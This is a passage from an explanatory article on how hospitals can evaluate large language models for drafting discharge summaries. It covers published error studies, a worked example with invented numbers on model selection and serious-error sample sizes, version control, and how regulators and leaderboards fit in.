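Results from other studies depend on what they measure. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays, changing on average 31.5% of each summary written by the model and 44.8% of each one written by a colleague. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant,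 although the average potential for harm was low. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these findings are mainly useful for showing which kinds of errors to look for.

*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports that the summaries were generally accurate and that most failures were subtle distortions or over-interpretations, though a few were severe. A reviewer has to read the patient's record to notice such errors or to see what the summary left out.

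Small tests can't rule out rare errors. A team at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, selected 52 hospital stays for *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, using 43 to develop its prompts and nine for the test. Even if all nine summaries had been free of serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could have been as high as 28% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

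### A worked example: choosing a model for discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year and wants a model to draft their discharge summaries, which doctors will edit and sign. All the numbers about this hospital and its models are invented.

The hospital starts with a public board's scores for writing clinical notes, because overall rank and MedQA are poor guides to this task. It lists the eight models whose ranges of ranks overlap with the leader's. It then removes three that are due for retirement within a year and two whose makers have no contract with the hospital that covers sending them patient records. Models A, B and C remain.

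For each of the three models, the hospital writes down the snapshot, the host and the settings it would use. It then connects to all three through the route that doctors would use, and gives each model the same instructions and the same part of the patient record. The record must stop at discharge, because the model can copy the answer from a letter written afterwards.

To choose between them, the hospital has each model draft summaries for the same 150 patients. Clinicians mark each draft that needs major changes, without seeing which model wrote it. Microsoft has released an open-source program for hospitals to run their own model tests, but the hospital can also do a small comparison like this with a spreadsheet.

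| Model | Drafts needing major changes | Cost per summary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27 of 150 (18%) | $0.12 |
| B | 30 of 150 (20%) | $0.05 |
| C | 46 of 150 (31%) | $0.04 |

For 37 patients, either A's draft or C's needed major changes but not both, and it was C's in 28 of those cases. McNemar's test gives z = 19/√37, or 3.1, so A is clearly better than C. A and B differ by three drafts, which could easily be chance. The hospital chooses B because it costs less than half as much as A. If A led B on the leaderboard, that lead wouldn't be a good reason to pay more.

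### Setting and testing the safety limit

The comparison shows that B is one of the better models, but not that it is safe. Before reading more drafts, the hospital defines a serious error as one that could cause lasting harm or death if the next doctor relied on the summary. Leaving out a suspicious finding on a scan would count, as would stating the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

The hospital decides that the rate of serious errors in unedited drafts must be below 1%, with 95% confidence. Even a 1% rate would mean 200 serious errors a year in 20,000 summaries, and doctors would have to catch all of them. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting pass marks and sample sizes in advance. Doing so also stops people from relaxing the limit for a model they already like.

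The number of drafts needed depends on how many serious errors the test allows:

| Serious errors allowed | Drafts to review | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.3% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 71% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% |

In every row, a model with a true serious-error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing. The smallest test protects patients as well as the larger ones, but it would reject a good model more often than not, so the hospital chooses 773 drafts. For a limit of 0.1%, it would have to find no serious errors in at least 2,995 drafts, which is more than most hospitals could review.

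The sample should be new, because the hospital may have adjusted its prompt after seeing the first 150 patients. It should also include consecutive discharges, so that nobody can leave out complicated cases. The simplest method is to have the model draft a summary for every patient who goes home over two weeks, while the treating doctors write their own as usual without seeing the drafts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) proposes the same intermediate step for judge models before they influence care.

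Reviewers need about 258 hours to check 773 drafts against the patients' records, at 20 minutes per draft. If they find two serious errors, model B passes, because up to three are allowed and the upper limit for the true rate of serious errors is about 0.8%.

That assumes the reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 80% of them, the upper limit rises to just over 1%, and B no longer passes. The hospital can estimate the share they catch by slipping in drafts with known errors and counting how many of those errors they find. It should do this before the test and review more drafts if the share is low.

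The result also applies only to patients as a whole. If 77 of the 773 needed an interpreter and none of their drafts had a serious error, the rate for that group could still be as high as 3.8%. A hospital with particular reason to worry about one group of patients has to review extra drafts from that group.

If B had made four serious errors, the hospital could change the prompt and test it again, but only on a new sample. Adding drafts to the old sample until the result looks acceptable would give a bad model several chances to pass.

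The same reviewers should also check some summaries written by doctors, mixed in with the drafts. If the doctors' own summaries have serious errors 2% of the time, rejecting a model with a 1.2% rate could leave patients worse off. The hospital might then revise its limit for the next test and record its reasons.

### Fixing the version and testing again

The hospital's result comes from one snapshot in one set-up, so the contract with the vendor should name the snapshot, host, system prompt and settings, and forbid changes without notice. It should also give the hospital access to the old and new versions at the same time, so that the hospital can compare them on the same patients.

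If four clinicians can each spare four hours a week, reading 773 drafts takes 16 weeks. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a model, which would leave about two months for everything else. It may give only two weeks' notice for a preview model, and the hospital would then not have time to test a replacement.

Not every change needs the full test:

1. After a change to the prompt, host or record system, the hospital reruns 200 stored cases and has clinicians read the drafts that differ in substance from the old ones.
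2. If that check finds a new kind of serious error, or if the vendor moves to a new snapshot, the hospital repeats the full test on new patients.
3. Even if nothing seems to have changed, staff review 50 signed summaries a month against the records. This shows which errors doctors are missing, and whether they have started to sign drafts without reading them carefully.

Using models as judges can reduce the amount of output that people have to read. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians listed the key facts that a discharge summary should contain, and a jury of models checked whether the summary included them. The jury's agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.67 for a single expert.

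Judges do worse with vaguer questions. Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026), in *CareTransition-Audit*, had 11 models check 50 discharge summaries against a list of 46 questions. The best models' agreement with clinicians was only about 0.5, and all of them had trouble recognising ambiguous documentation. A list of key facts is also a poor way to find an invented diagnosis that isn't on it. After a small change, the hospital can use a jury to find missing facts, but the full test still needs people.

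Models that act on their own also need their actions tested. A model that writes the summary and books the follow-up appointment can write a perfect summary and still book the wrong clinic. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) argues that tests of such systems should cover the safety of each step and the resources used, as well as the final output.

### How regulators treat evidence and model changes

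Medical device regulators face the same problem as this hospital, because a product can change after they have reviewed it. Since December 2022, US law has addressed this by letting a company submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its product. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each.

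The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't count as a "substantial modification", so they don't require a new assessment. In October 2023, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles under which change plans should be limited in scope and based on risk and evidence.

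None of these three texts gives a public leaderboard any role. This makes sense because a regulator reviews a particular product for a stated use, while a leaderboard usually ranks general models without the product's instructions, search or users. A benchmark could still be one of the tests in a change plan. For example, a company might commit to replacing its model only if the new one passes the same private test as the old one, with a fixed limit on serious errors. A commitment to always use the top model on MedHELM would be a bad plan, since a new model can take the top place before anyone has tested it in the product.

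*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that before anyone relies on a model without supervision, there should be evidence of how it performs in the intended workflow. McKinney and colleagues describe similar stages of evidence, from benchmarks on old data to silent use and then a randomised comparison with routine care. A leaderboard belongs to the first stage. Wu and colleagues think automated safety tests like theirs may eventually become a standard part of clearance for clinical decision tools. Benchmarks would then have a larger role, but as a minimum standard instead of a ranking.

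Some tools that only draft documents may not count as medical devices, depending on the country and what they do. The hospital's own test and contract may then be patients' main protection.

Officials can still use rankings for less risky decisions, such as which models to include in a publicly funded trial. A health ministry could also require every vendor that sells to public hospitals to submit its product to an independent leaderboard and allow the result to be published. This would make it harder for companies to stay off a leaderboard when they expect a bad score.

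### Why an imperfect ranking can still beat vendors' claims

Without public leaderboards, hospitals would compare models mostly using figures from the companies that sell them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* describes a typical case. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant beat physicians' answers in all five categories of its own tests, and that its rate of incorrect health statements had fallen by 71% in two months. Both claims may be true, but a 71% fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, and a hospital would want to know which. OpenAI also chose the questions, the comparison and when to announce the result.

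An independent leaderboard at least gives competing models the same questions, and the people who run it have less reason than a model's developer to hide a bad result. Its mistakes are also easier to find. Outsiders can recalculate MedHELM's win rates from its published scores and see that the top models are nearly tied, but they can seldom check a press release this way.

A ranking can be useful for a shortlist without being very accurate. If the higher-ranked of two models is better at the hospital's task 76% of the time, as MedQA's overall tau suggests, choosing by rank is much better than choosing at random. For tasks like extracting information from records, where the figure is about 60%, the hospital should keep more models on its list or look for a leaderboard that tests a more similar task.

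The danger of a public ranking is that many hospitals may follow it at once. Buyers know that vendors' claims can't all be right, because they contradict each other. But a well-known university leaderboard with a faulty answer key could lead hundreds of hospitals to choose the same unsuitable model, and the university's name would make them less likely to check. This is a good reason to keep rankings out of safety approvals. Hospitals can still reasonably use them to draw up a shortlist if they test the candidates locally, which gives them a chance to discover that the ranking was wrong.
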